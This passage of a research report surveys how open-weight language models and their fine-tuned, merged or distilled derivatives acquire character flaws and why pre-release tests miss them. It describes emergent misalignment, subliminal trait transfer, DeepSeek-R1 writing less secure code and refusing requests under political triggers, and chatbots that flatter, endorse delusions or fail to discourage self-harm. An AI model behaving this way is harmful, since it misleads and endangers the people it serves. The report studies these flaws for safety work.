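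Someone who builds on the chat version of most of these models therefore starts with a model that readily gives in to such cues. Building on the pretrained version may avoid the problem, but they would then have to teach the model to hold a conversation, and OLMo 2 became suggestible during that kind of training. Starting from the pretrained version helps only if the new training data do not have the same flaw as the original developer's.

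Gupta and colleagues did not compare derivatives of both versions, so this remains an inference. They also tested fairly small models that answered with one letter, without reasoning first. The results could be quite different for how a model treats someone who confides in it.

The pretrained Qwen model is an exception, since it flipped more often than its chat version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may have taught the pretrained model some of their habits. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation, but if it is right, a pretrained model can already carry traces of an older chat model's character.

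The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they appear to disagree about whether pretraining or later training causes biases. Itzhak and colleagues compared the overall pattern of biases in already fine-tuned models, while Gupta and colleagues compared how often models gave in before and after fine-tuning. Pretraining could influence which biases fine-tuning brings out, and fine-tuning could determine how strongly they appear.

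### How harmless training erodes caution

Developers teach chat models to refuse dangerous requests mainly through fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can undo that training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even training on harmless examples could make a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites one group that deliberately removed the safeguards from Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing and another that needed only about a hundred examples.

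The erosion that Qi and colleagues described makes a model generally less resistant to misuse. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (September 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues found a narrower kind that is harder to notice. They trained models on advice that was good in one setting, then asked about another where the same advice would be bad. For example, researchers should usually keep their data so that others can check their results, but a mobile app should not keep its users' private data without good reason.

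The team fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples for each of three subjects. After training on animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal, the models gave bad answers about gender equality among people 29.2–51.1% of the time, up from 0.6–3.4%. After training on sharing and preserving research data, they gave bad answers about privacy 11.9–31.2% of the time, up from 0.2–2.4%. Training on descriptions of animals leaping from cliffs and soldiers in combat raised the rate of bad answers about physical safety by about 11 percentage points in the Qwen models and about 6 in the Llama models, which had started with much higher rates.

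Bakman and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent questions internally. A question about research data and a question about app data produce similar activations, so training that changes the response to one also changes the response to the other.

General safety tests mostly missed the problem. On a standard set of questions for detecting broad misbehaviour, none of the fine-tuned models gave bad answers more than 2% of the time. Mixing general safety examples into the training data did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the new training examples four to one. Adding good examples from the affected subject helped, but that requires knowing which subject is affected.

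These effects may differ in size in ordinary fine-tunes. To show that the effect was possible, the team used a language model to write matching pairs of training examples and test questions, then made the questions harder. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The team also found context confusion with Dolly, an existing instruction dataset, so the confusion does not depend entirely on data designed to produce it.

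A company that fine-tunes a careful chat model for farmers or archivists could have this problem even if its training data contains no bad examples. Neither checking that data nor looking at the parent model's test results would reveal it.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also give a model a bad character that its parent did not display. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to programming. Broadly bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

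The reported rate of bad answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues observed bad answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

In a July 2026 study, Nadaf investigated why such a narrow lesson spreads, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model write an answer under neutral instructions, then fed the answer back to it twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions. These directions form a persona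 structure that existed before anyone trained the model on bad examples.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the structure from its activations at every step:

h ← h − UUᵀh

Here h is the activations, and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the structure. The second term is the part of h that lies within the structure, so subtracting it leaves only the part outside it. The fine-tuned model gave broadly misaligned answers 27.7% of the time without this intervention and 0.0% of the time with it. Removing a random structure of the same size gave a rate of 27.5%. When Nadaf added the structure to the activations of the original chat model, which had received no bad training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

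These results are good evidence that the structure helps to produce misalignment in this model, but the intervention was imprecise. The model also learned none of the bad advice in the training data, so Nadaf may have removed any ability to portray a bad adviser. Removing the structure after the model was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

Nadaf also could not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the security course in the model's answers. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the course versions did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Because the structure came from a chat model, the study cannot show whether pretraining or later fine-tuning produced it.

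If Nadaf is right, a parent model that behaves well can still pass on a susceptibility to bad training, so testing the parent's answers would not show how its derivatives will respond to a small amount of bad data.

### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, offer a different explanation. They start from the persona selection model, an account by Anthropic researchers in which a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and later training settles on one of them, the assistant. On that account, training on insecure code pushes the model towards a darker character it has already learned. Costa and Vicente argue that training like this also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They call this persona-model collapse and say it can happen alongside a shift to a darker character.

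Researchers fine-tuned four large models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model then answered 30 questions about moral values while playing 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. It answered every question ten times in each role, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question in the same role. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the decline came from fine-tuning in general.

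The models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models gave both low ratings when playing toxic characters. This is further evidence that the training had not simply turned the models into villains.

Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of one Qwen model and found that its representations of different characters varied along fewer directions after they trained it on insecure code. The difference from the control was clear only in the final layers, and they trained the model only once on each kind of code. Their evidence suggests that the characters became somewhat less distinct, but it does not rule out Nadaf's explanation.

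Before releasing a model's weights, a developer could check the model for a dangerous persona structure, but would have less to look for if fine-tuning instead causes the damage by blurring characters together.

### Predicting how far a new trait spreads

Someone who fine-tunes a model may be able to estimate how far a bad trait will spread without knowing which explanation is right. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, published in November, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured the same trait on other subjects. They found that the two rates were closely related:

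Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in)

p_in is how often the trait appears on the subject used in training, and p_out is how often it appears on another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope, β, is how strongly p_out rises with p_in, and α is the starting level.

For a given pair of subjects, such as medicine and home repairs, roughly the same line fitted models from different families. When the line was fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth, it typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. The line for unsafe advice sometimes failed. For example, from extreme sports to medicine, its slope was 0.16 for one OLMo model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models.

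Some models learned a trait much more readily than others, so the choice of parent still mattered. But among models that had learned the trait to the same degree, the parent usually made little difference to how far the trait spread.

Training only the last few layers of a model reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of sycophancy. Whichever layers were trained, a model that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about finance, security and sports at nearly the same rate. Anyone whose fine-tuning teaches a model flattery in one subject should therefore expect it in others. Mukherjee and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much, but it works only for traits that someone thinks to measure, and in subjects where someone has already fitted the line it relies on.

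### Subliminal learning

Distillation can pass on a trait that is visible in the teacher's answers. If those answers are full of flattery, the student learns to flatter too, much as a habit of mentioning goblins passed to a later OpenAI model through answers in its training data. A careful developer could try to prevent this by deleting the flattering answers before training.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that deleting every mention of a trait from a teacher model's outputs may not stop a student model trained on them from acquiring it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune the student on what remains. When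 asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than before.

Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs then tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, even if the outputs have nothing to do with cats. They found no such transfer between models that started from different weights.

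In most later experiments, too, a shared starting model made a large difference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters passed on some of that skill through answers to unrelated questions, but only to a student built on the same model. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

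A shared starting model does not seem strictly necessary, though. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same Qwen model then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that teacher and student need not share starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. Ordinary text seems to carry preferences between model families better than numbers do.

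The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter used in training and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student that named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training named them in 50.4% afterwards with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without it. Whether subliminal learning requires adapters is unresolved. Nief and colleagues conclude that it is an artefact of them, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that it can occur without them.

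Most of these experiments tested a liking for an animal, which is easy to measure but is weak evidence of how strongly flattery or dishonesty would pass this way. The risk is probably greatest when someone uses one fine-tune of a model to write training data for another fine-tune of the same model. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 do not share its weights, so whatever character they took from it probably came mainly from the visible content of its answers.

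### Merged models

A bad trait from one component does not always become weaker in a merge. *AlignMerge* (2025) summarises earlier research in which one misaligned component could dominate the safety behaviour of the whole merge, while scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Someone who tested only the merged model's coding ability would not notice the problem. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a merge may behave unsafely even if none of its components does.

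Nadaf, by contrast, found that combining four adapters, each trained on bad data about a different subject, shifted answers less towards misalignment than three of the four did separately. One difference is that all four components were bad, and their changes to the same weights may have interfered with each other. There is no general rule for predicting a merged model's character from its parts.

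A merge can also lose a good trait. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging Gemma and Qwen chat models with their pretrained versions. As the share of pretrained weights rose, the merged models' safety scores on a test for toxic text fell to about the level of the pretrained models. The paper argues that this adds no new risk, because anyone could already download the pretrained version. That may be true of deliberate misuse, but someone chatting with the merged model may reasonably expect it to be as civil as the chat version.

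### Why a derivative needs its own tests

Safety tests apply to a particular set of weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that a model that passes can have derivatives that would fail, that nothing ensures anyone tests them before use, and that the gap grows with each generation. It draws on research about stripping safeguards, but the parent's test results may also no longer apply after harmless fine-tuning, merging or distillation. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse public fine-tunes without repeating the parent's safety training.

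A bad result for the original model does not automatically apply to its derivatives either. If a developer finds that its chat model flatters people, a derivative built on the pretrained version may never have had the fault, and one built on the chat version may have lost it in later training. The developer's warning gives owners of derivatives a reason to test their models, but they cannot know from the warning alone whether those models have the fault.

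According to *SafeTune* (2026), which introduces a software library for measuring and repairing lost safety behaviour, the person who did the fine-tuning is best placed to run those tests. That person has both models and knows what was in the new training data. They can give the parent and the derivative the same conversations and compare the answers, including on subjects close to the training data, where context confusion is most likely. They should use the system prompt that customers will get, since a trait can appear under one prompt and not another. They should also test the exact file they intend to run, since quantisation brought back some of R1's refusals.

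A company that only downloads the derivative may not know which version of the parent the maker started from or what the training data contained, but it can still test the model's behaviour. The original developer can help by publishing, along with its warning, the test conversations that exposed the fault. Owners could then run the same test on private derivatives that the developer will never see.

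## Character flaws that surface after release

A developer can warn the owners of derivatives about a fault only after somebody notices it, which may be long after the weights are public. A late-surfacing flaw is a character fault that a model had at release but people recognised only later. An open-weight model's published file doesn't change, so anyone who kept a copy can run it again to check whether the fault was there from the start.

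Other problems can look similar to users but have different remedies.

| Problem | Present in the released weights? | Recognised at release? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-surfacing flaw | Yes | No | The flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o |
| Known and accepted flaw | Yes | Yes | GPT-5.5's liking for goblins, which OpenAI tried to suppress with an instruction |
| Flaw added by a later fine-tune | No | It did not exist yet | Bad privacy advice from a model that someone fine-tuned on research data management |
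| Change in public standards | The behaviour was | People knew of the behaviour but did not call it a fault | A companion model that agrees with everything, once people decide that this is harmful |

Better testing before release could catch some flaws that would otherwise surface later. It would not help when the developer knew about a flaw and released the model anyway, and developers cannot test a model against a standard that nobody holds yet. If later fine-tuning added a flaw, the original developer has nothing to correct in its own weights.

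The categories overlap. A developer may know about a fault and not disclose it, so it surfaces late only for everyone else. Chatbots that encourage delusions also fit more than one category, because the behaviour was an unrecognised fault in some models and public standards were changing at the same time. People had long known that chatbots were agreeable, but the harm this could do to someone losing touch with reality became a public issue only in 2025, when the US Congress held five hearings on chatbots and mental health.

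### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

After R1's evasions about Chinese politics had become well known, the security company CrowdStrike looked for a less obvious fault by testing whether political words in the model's instructions made its code less secure. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported the results in November, ten months after the model's release. Part of the finding had been public since September, when the OECD listed it in an incident log as *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025).

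CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers then added phrases describing the customer, such as "for a financial institution", "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China has banned. They paired each task with 121 prompt settings, including one with no added phrase, and sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 per model. They ran R1 from its published weights so that filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results.

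An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt contained no trigger words, and in 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about one extra vulnerable program for every 12 requests. The relative rise is 43%, which CrowdStrike rounded up to "almost 50%" in the text and "up to 50%" in its introduction. Someone who saw only the 50% figure could easily conclude that half of R1's code was insecure.

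R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases R1 drew up a detailed plan in its reasoning, then declined in one sentence. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the weights. Unlike the insecure code, which was a new discovery, the refusals are an extension of the censorship that Perplexity had tried to remove with R1 1776.

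In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 produced one that looked finished but let anyone open the administrator's page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe security holes every time. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the faults were much milder. They do not report how many times they made either request.

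### How far to trust the result

The evidence about refusals is convincing because the gap between R1 and the other models was so large. The evidence about insecure code is weaker. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst examples. CrowdStrike gave the 27.2% rate for one very specific setting and no comparable figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general, which Uren assumed were lower. He also noted that a Western open-weight model produced vulnerable code 16% of the time without any trigger, compared with 19% for R1.

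The arithmetic supports his suspicion. Each setting received 250 requests (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. A rate of 19% would be about 48, if the baseline also comes from a single setting. Even if the wording had no effect, two samples of 250 would differ by that much about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike had 120 settings to compare with the baseline, so chance alone could produce three or four gaps that large, in either direction. Answers to the same task also tend to resemble each other, which makes large chance differences more likely.

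CrowdStrike reports that mentions of the Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. If that holds across all the settings that include each name, it is better evidence than the Tibet example. But the company did not publish the rates for each name, so outsiders cannot check this.

CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when companies worry about insecure code. That is a reason to want the full figures, but not to dismiss the study, which describes its method in some detail. The company says it does not know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line may instead have caused emergent misalignment, by teaching the model to associate certain names with bad things and so to behave badly when they appear. CrowdStrike did not examine R1's activations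 or retrain a model to test this hypothesis.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of CrowdStrike's result. The closest later work is *SecDrift* (2026), which included R1 and tested whether naming an industry in the prompt changes the security of the code a model writes. It found no significant effect and concluded that the choice of model mattered more. But an industry is not a political trigger, and R1 returned code for only 43% of its prompts in that study, so *SecDrift* neither confirms nor refutes CrowdStrike's result.

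If the flaw is real, it had reached at least one derivative by the time anyone noticed. CrowdStrike tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and found largely the same pattern, often in a more extreme form.

### Simulated users with growing delusions

In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Tim Hua tested how 11 models respond to users who are losing touch with reality. xAI's Grok-4 played nine characters, including a data analyst who finds hidden patterns in prime numbers and eventually plans to sell her house to fund her research. Each character sent 12 increasingly disturbed messages to the model under test. Grok-4 then graded the replies on whether the model recommended professional help, how strongly it pushed back and how far it confirmed the delusion, and on nine criteria from a therapy manual.

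DeepSeek-V3 was by far the worst model. It encouraged one character who announced a plan to jump from a peak to test whether the world was a simulation. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, pushed back most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to do what users asked, but in some conversations it later contradicted their delusions and told them to seek help.

All three are open-weight models, yet they behaved very differently. Some hosted models also did badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT both played along with delusions before objecting. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not cause this flaw, but it limits what the developer can do about it afterwards. OpenAI could move ChatGPT's users to GPT-5, which did much better in Hua's test, but DeepSeek could not move the people who had downloaded V3.

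Hua, who is not a psychiatrist, presented this as a small project, and it cost about $100. He chose some of the characters because they brought out bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Grok-4 wrote the users' messages and graded the replies, so any bias it had about delusional people would have affected both. Readers objected that real users write shorter and messier messages.

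An answer can also be good by one measure and bad by another. A model can recommend help and still feed a delusion, as when gpt-oss-20b gave one character a checklist for recognising when his "premium access" to his own brain had begun. Kimi K2's blunt rejections scored well for pushing back, but the therapy manual advises against confronting a patient that way.

Other tests also found large differences between open-weight models. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a benchmark by Sam Paech in which Kimi K2 plays a trusting user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. DeepSeek's updated R1-0528 had the lowest safety score, 22.4 out of 100, while gpt-oss-120b flatly denied delusional ideas. GPT-5 had the highest score, 87, but it was also the model used to judge the conversations.

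*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by sending each the same 30 messages, one a day. The messages came from a fictional user who begins by asking about online privacy and gradually comes to believe that technology is being used against him. Four trained psychology students rated whether each model recognised that he might be ill. DeepSeek-V3, the only open-weight model tested, never recognised this in the 30 days, and it mentioned professional help only once, on day 3. Three hosted models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) also never recognised it. Each model had only one conversation, so another run might have gone differently.

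### Conversations with people who were harmed

The strongest of these studies uses conversations with real users instead of invented ones. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm, including delusions, from using chatbots. They selected 589 excerpts, most from conversations with GPT-4o, and removed identifying details. They then gave each tested model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and asked it to write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

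The two Qwen models in the study are open-weight. The table gives results for two of the 16 behaviours.

| Model | Weights | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | Open | 19.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 32.1% | 37.4% |
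| Grok 4.20 | Hosted | 62.3% | 37.4% |

Both Qwen models endorsed delusions much less often than Grok 4.20, but they were the least likely of these six models to discourage self-harm. They hardly ever encouraged it either, and the smaller model never did. A developer that tested only for harmful encouragement would have seen nearly perfect scores and missed their failure to discourage self-harm.

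Moore and colleagues chose conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. The 18 people may not represent others who have been harmed. The judging method was about 78% accurate in earlier checks against human annotators, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 5.7% and 70.0% is too large for judging errors alone to explain.

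### Why tests before release miss such flaws

Many safety tests use one question or a short exchange, but some flaws appear only in long conversations. Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to several hundred earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. By that point in a conversation, a user might have come to depend on the model. They measured the effect of length only on GPT-5.4, so the effect on the Qwen models could be larger or smaller.

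A short test can also fail to distinguish a model that responds slowly from one that never responds properly. In the study by Sterna and colleagues, only four of the 15 models had raised the possibility of illness after 12 of the 30 messages. Seven more did so between day 14 and day 26, and four never did. The early messages were fairly mild, so a model that waited was not necessarily at fault, but someone who stopped at message 12 could not have told the seven slow models from the four that never raised it.

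The choice of fictional user also matters. Claude Sonnet 4 did well with Hua's characters, but it scored below GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench and never recognised the problem in the 30-day test. Hua found the same contrast when he tried messages from his test and Spiral-Bench on Claude's website. He guessed that Claude responded to obvious signs of stress, such as a divorce or a lost job, which his characters had and Paech's mostly lacked. Another benchmark, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), uses 16 scripted cases of 12 turns. Clegg (2025), in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, reports that Claude 4 came first on all three of the benchmark's measures. A developer who saw only that result and Hua's would have had good reason to think the model was safe.

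Some flaws have a rare trigger. Few people would ask for a payment program for a bank in Tibet, and fewer would compare it with the same program for a bank with no stated location. CrowdStrike found this flaw because it suspected a political bias and designed prompts to look for it. A trigger that nobody suspects could stay hidden for much longer.

People also use models in ways the developer did not test. They write their own system prompts, add memory of earlier conversations and build companionship apps on models meant for office work. When Moore and colleagues replayed the old conversations to GPT-4o, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Part of the drop was inevitable, because they had picked the worst conversations. But they think the original users' system prompts and memory features may also have had an effect, which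 a replay without them would miss. The developer of an open-weight model is even less likely to reproduce real use, because it may never see the instructions other companies write.

Developers do not find flaws in traits they do not measure, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o's flattery. Good results on other traits are a poor substitute for testing the trait itself. Moore and colleagues found no reliable link between delusional behaviour and a model's size, release date or use of reasoning, so a developer cannot assume that a bigger or newer model will be free of the problem.

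### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with this result, take the value of p at which 3,000 clean tests in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

If a model shows no failures in 3,000 test conversations, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. If people then hold ten million conversations a day with the model, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The tests cannot rule out that number, though the real one could be much lower, even zero.

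This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. Test sets rarely meet either condition. Hua's 108 answers per model came from nine conversations of 12 messages each, so they contain much less information than answers from 108 separate conversations would. And if all 3,000 tests are short conversations, the bound doesn't cover the 400th message of a long one.

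Rare triggers are harder still. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the chance that 3,000 random prompts all miss it is:

(1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.997

If a trigger appeared in one of every million prompts, a developer who tested about 3,000 random prompts would have a 99.7% chance of missing it, even if the model failed every time the trigger appeared. The developer would need to test about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. After release, at ten million conversations a day of one prompt each, users would encounter it about ten times a day.

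Searching for a specific trigger is much more efficient than sampling at random, if someone has guessed the trigger. Anyone who suspected that R1 treated the Falun Gong differently could have confirmed the refusals with a handful of requests, because R1 refused nearly half of such requests.

The insecure code would have taken more work to detect, even for a tester who guessed the right phrase. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without the phrase, so one bad program for a customer in Tibet would have looked like an ordinary mistake. A tester would need about 400 independent answers with the phrase and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual level of statistical significance. CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each setting.

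After release, a user who receives a bad program or an alarming reply sees only one case, and needs many others to tell a pattern from an accident. The company running a hosted model may be able to find those cases in its records. With an open-weight model, they may be spread across dozens of hosts and thousands of private computers, and nobody can count them all.

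## Testing and staging before the weights are published

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can collect reports of bad answers in one place and correct every copy. If it finds a character flaw during that time, the consequence is usually a delay.

Most research on open-weight safety concerns dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. The worst case matters most for that risk, because one person who extracts the knowledge could do enormous harm. Character flaws mostly hurt people who use the model unmodified or talk to a version that someone fine-tuned for an innocent purpose. To catch these flaws, a developer has to test how the model treats ordinary people in long conversations and how ordinary modifications affect it. Someone could also deliberately train a published model to flatter people, but they could do the same with any other open model.

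### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives limited or hosted access first and publishes the weights later. The table lists the stages before publication.

| Stage | What it can reveal about character | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the developer's own staff | Odd habits and changes of tone in daily work | How the model treats people unlike the staff, such as users in distress |
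| Outside testers | Faults that specialists, such as psychiatrists, know how to look for | Effects that build up over weeks |
| Hosted access | How often a fault occurs among real users | Behaviour outside the developer's own service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How the character changes when customers train the model further | Merges, quantised copies and other changes that the service does not offer |

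Developers probably learn the most about a model's character during hosted access. OpenAI could estimate how much less GPT-5 flattered real users because it had a random sample of answers from early trials on live traffic. If OpenAI had published the weights of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after the same pre-release tests, people would have had copies before OpenAI recognised the flattery.

Hosted fine-tuning lets developers see what happens to derivatives while they can still change the parent model, though few describe it as a stage of release. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using it this way would usually not want to restrict the training data, because the point is to observe realistic use. They also discuss split deployment, in which users run part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The developer could end the trial by switching off its part.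 But the two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and researchers do not yet know how easily users could reconstruct the missing part.

A trial is good evidence only about the weights used in it, so a developer that finds a fault and retrains the model has a new model to test. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or method of release. The method of release matters because a hosted model runs with the developer's instructions and filters, which people who download the weights can leave out. Part of the hosted trial should therefore run without those instructions and filters.

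Compression can also mean that people use a different version of the model from the one that was tested. Perplexity, for example, evaluated R1 1776 at full precision but served a quantised copy. OpenAI largely avoided this problem with its gpt-oss models by storing most of the weights at about four bits each during the later stages of training, so that it tested and published the same compressed model.

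Developers sometimes publish the weights of a hosted model after they have replaced it, so its time in service acts as a long trial, even if nobody planned it that way. In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year. The public had already been using it for months. A developer in this position can review old complaints before deciding whether to publish, and can choose the version that behaved best. But people get an older model, and many will prefer a competitor's newer one.

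### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in June 2025, then moved the date to later in the summer. In July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced another delay. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he wanted more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, explained the high standard: "This one can't be deprecated." Deprecating a model means retiring it in favour of a newer one, as OpenAI often does with hosted models. The company released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, less than four weeks after Altman's announcement.

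The best-documented tests concerned biology and cyberattacks. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in both fields, with the resources a capable attacker would have (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The resulting models still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for "High" capability. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

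*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, said the delay might set an important precedent, but objected that OpenAI was applying its own framework voluntarily, with no external oversight. OpenAI did get a serious review of its malicious fine-tuning method from outside experts, though they could only advise. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the experts considered most urgent.

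Character received much less attention. The tests in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* cover prohibited content, attempts to get round the models' refusals, conflicts between instructions, invented facts and social bias. Some of these are relevant to character. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 49% of factual questions about people wrongly, compared with 36% for OpenAI's hosted o4-mini. Senator Blackburn complained about a similar fault in Gemma.

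OpenAI also tested gpt-oss-120b in conversations with many turns, including some about self-harm, and the model avoided unsafe answers 91% to 95% of the time. But these tests checked only whether the model broke OpenAI's content rules. A model can follow such rules and still fail to discourage someone from self-harm, as Moore and colleagues later found with two Qwen models.

The gpt-oss model card gives no score for sycophancy. It says only that the models' personality is similar to ChatGPT's because OpenAI trained them in a similar way, which was little reassurance three months after the company had rolled back a change to ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI published GPT-5's results on a sycophancy test two days after the card came out, so it had such a test and may have run it on gpt-oss without reporting the results. Both gpt-oss models later did better than DeepSeek's in outside tests with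 delusional users, but those tests came after the weights were public.

### Testing for ordinary use

A developer that runs a chat service can apply Moore and colleagues' method to its users' long conversations, with their permission, and have the new model reply at several points, such as after 10, 100 and 400 messages. A developer without such a service has to rely on simulated users or on conversations that researchers have collected.

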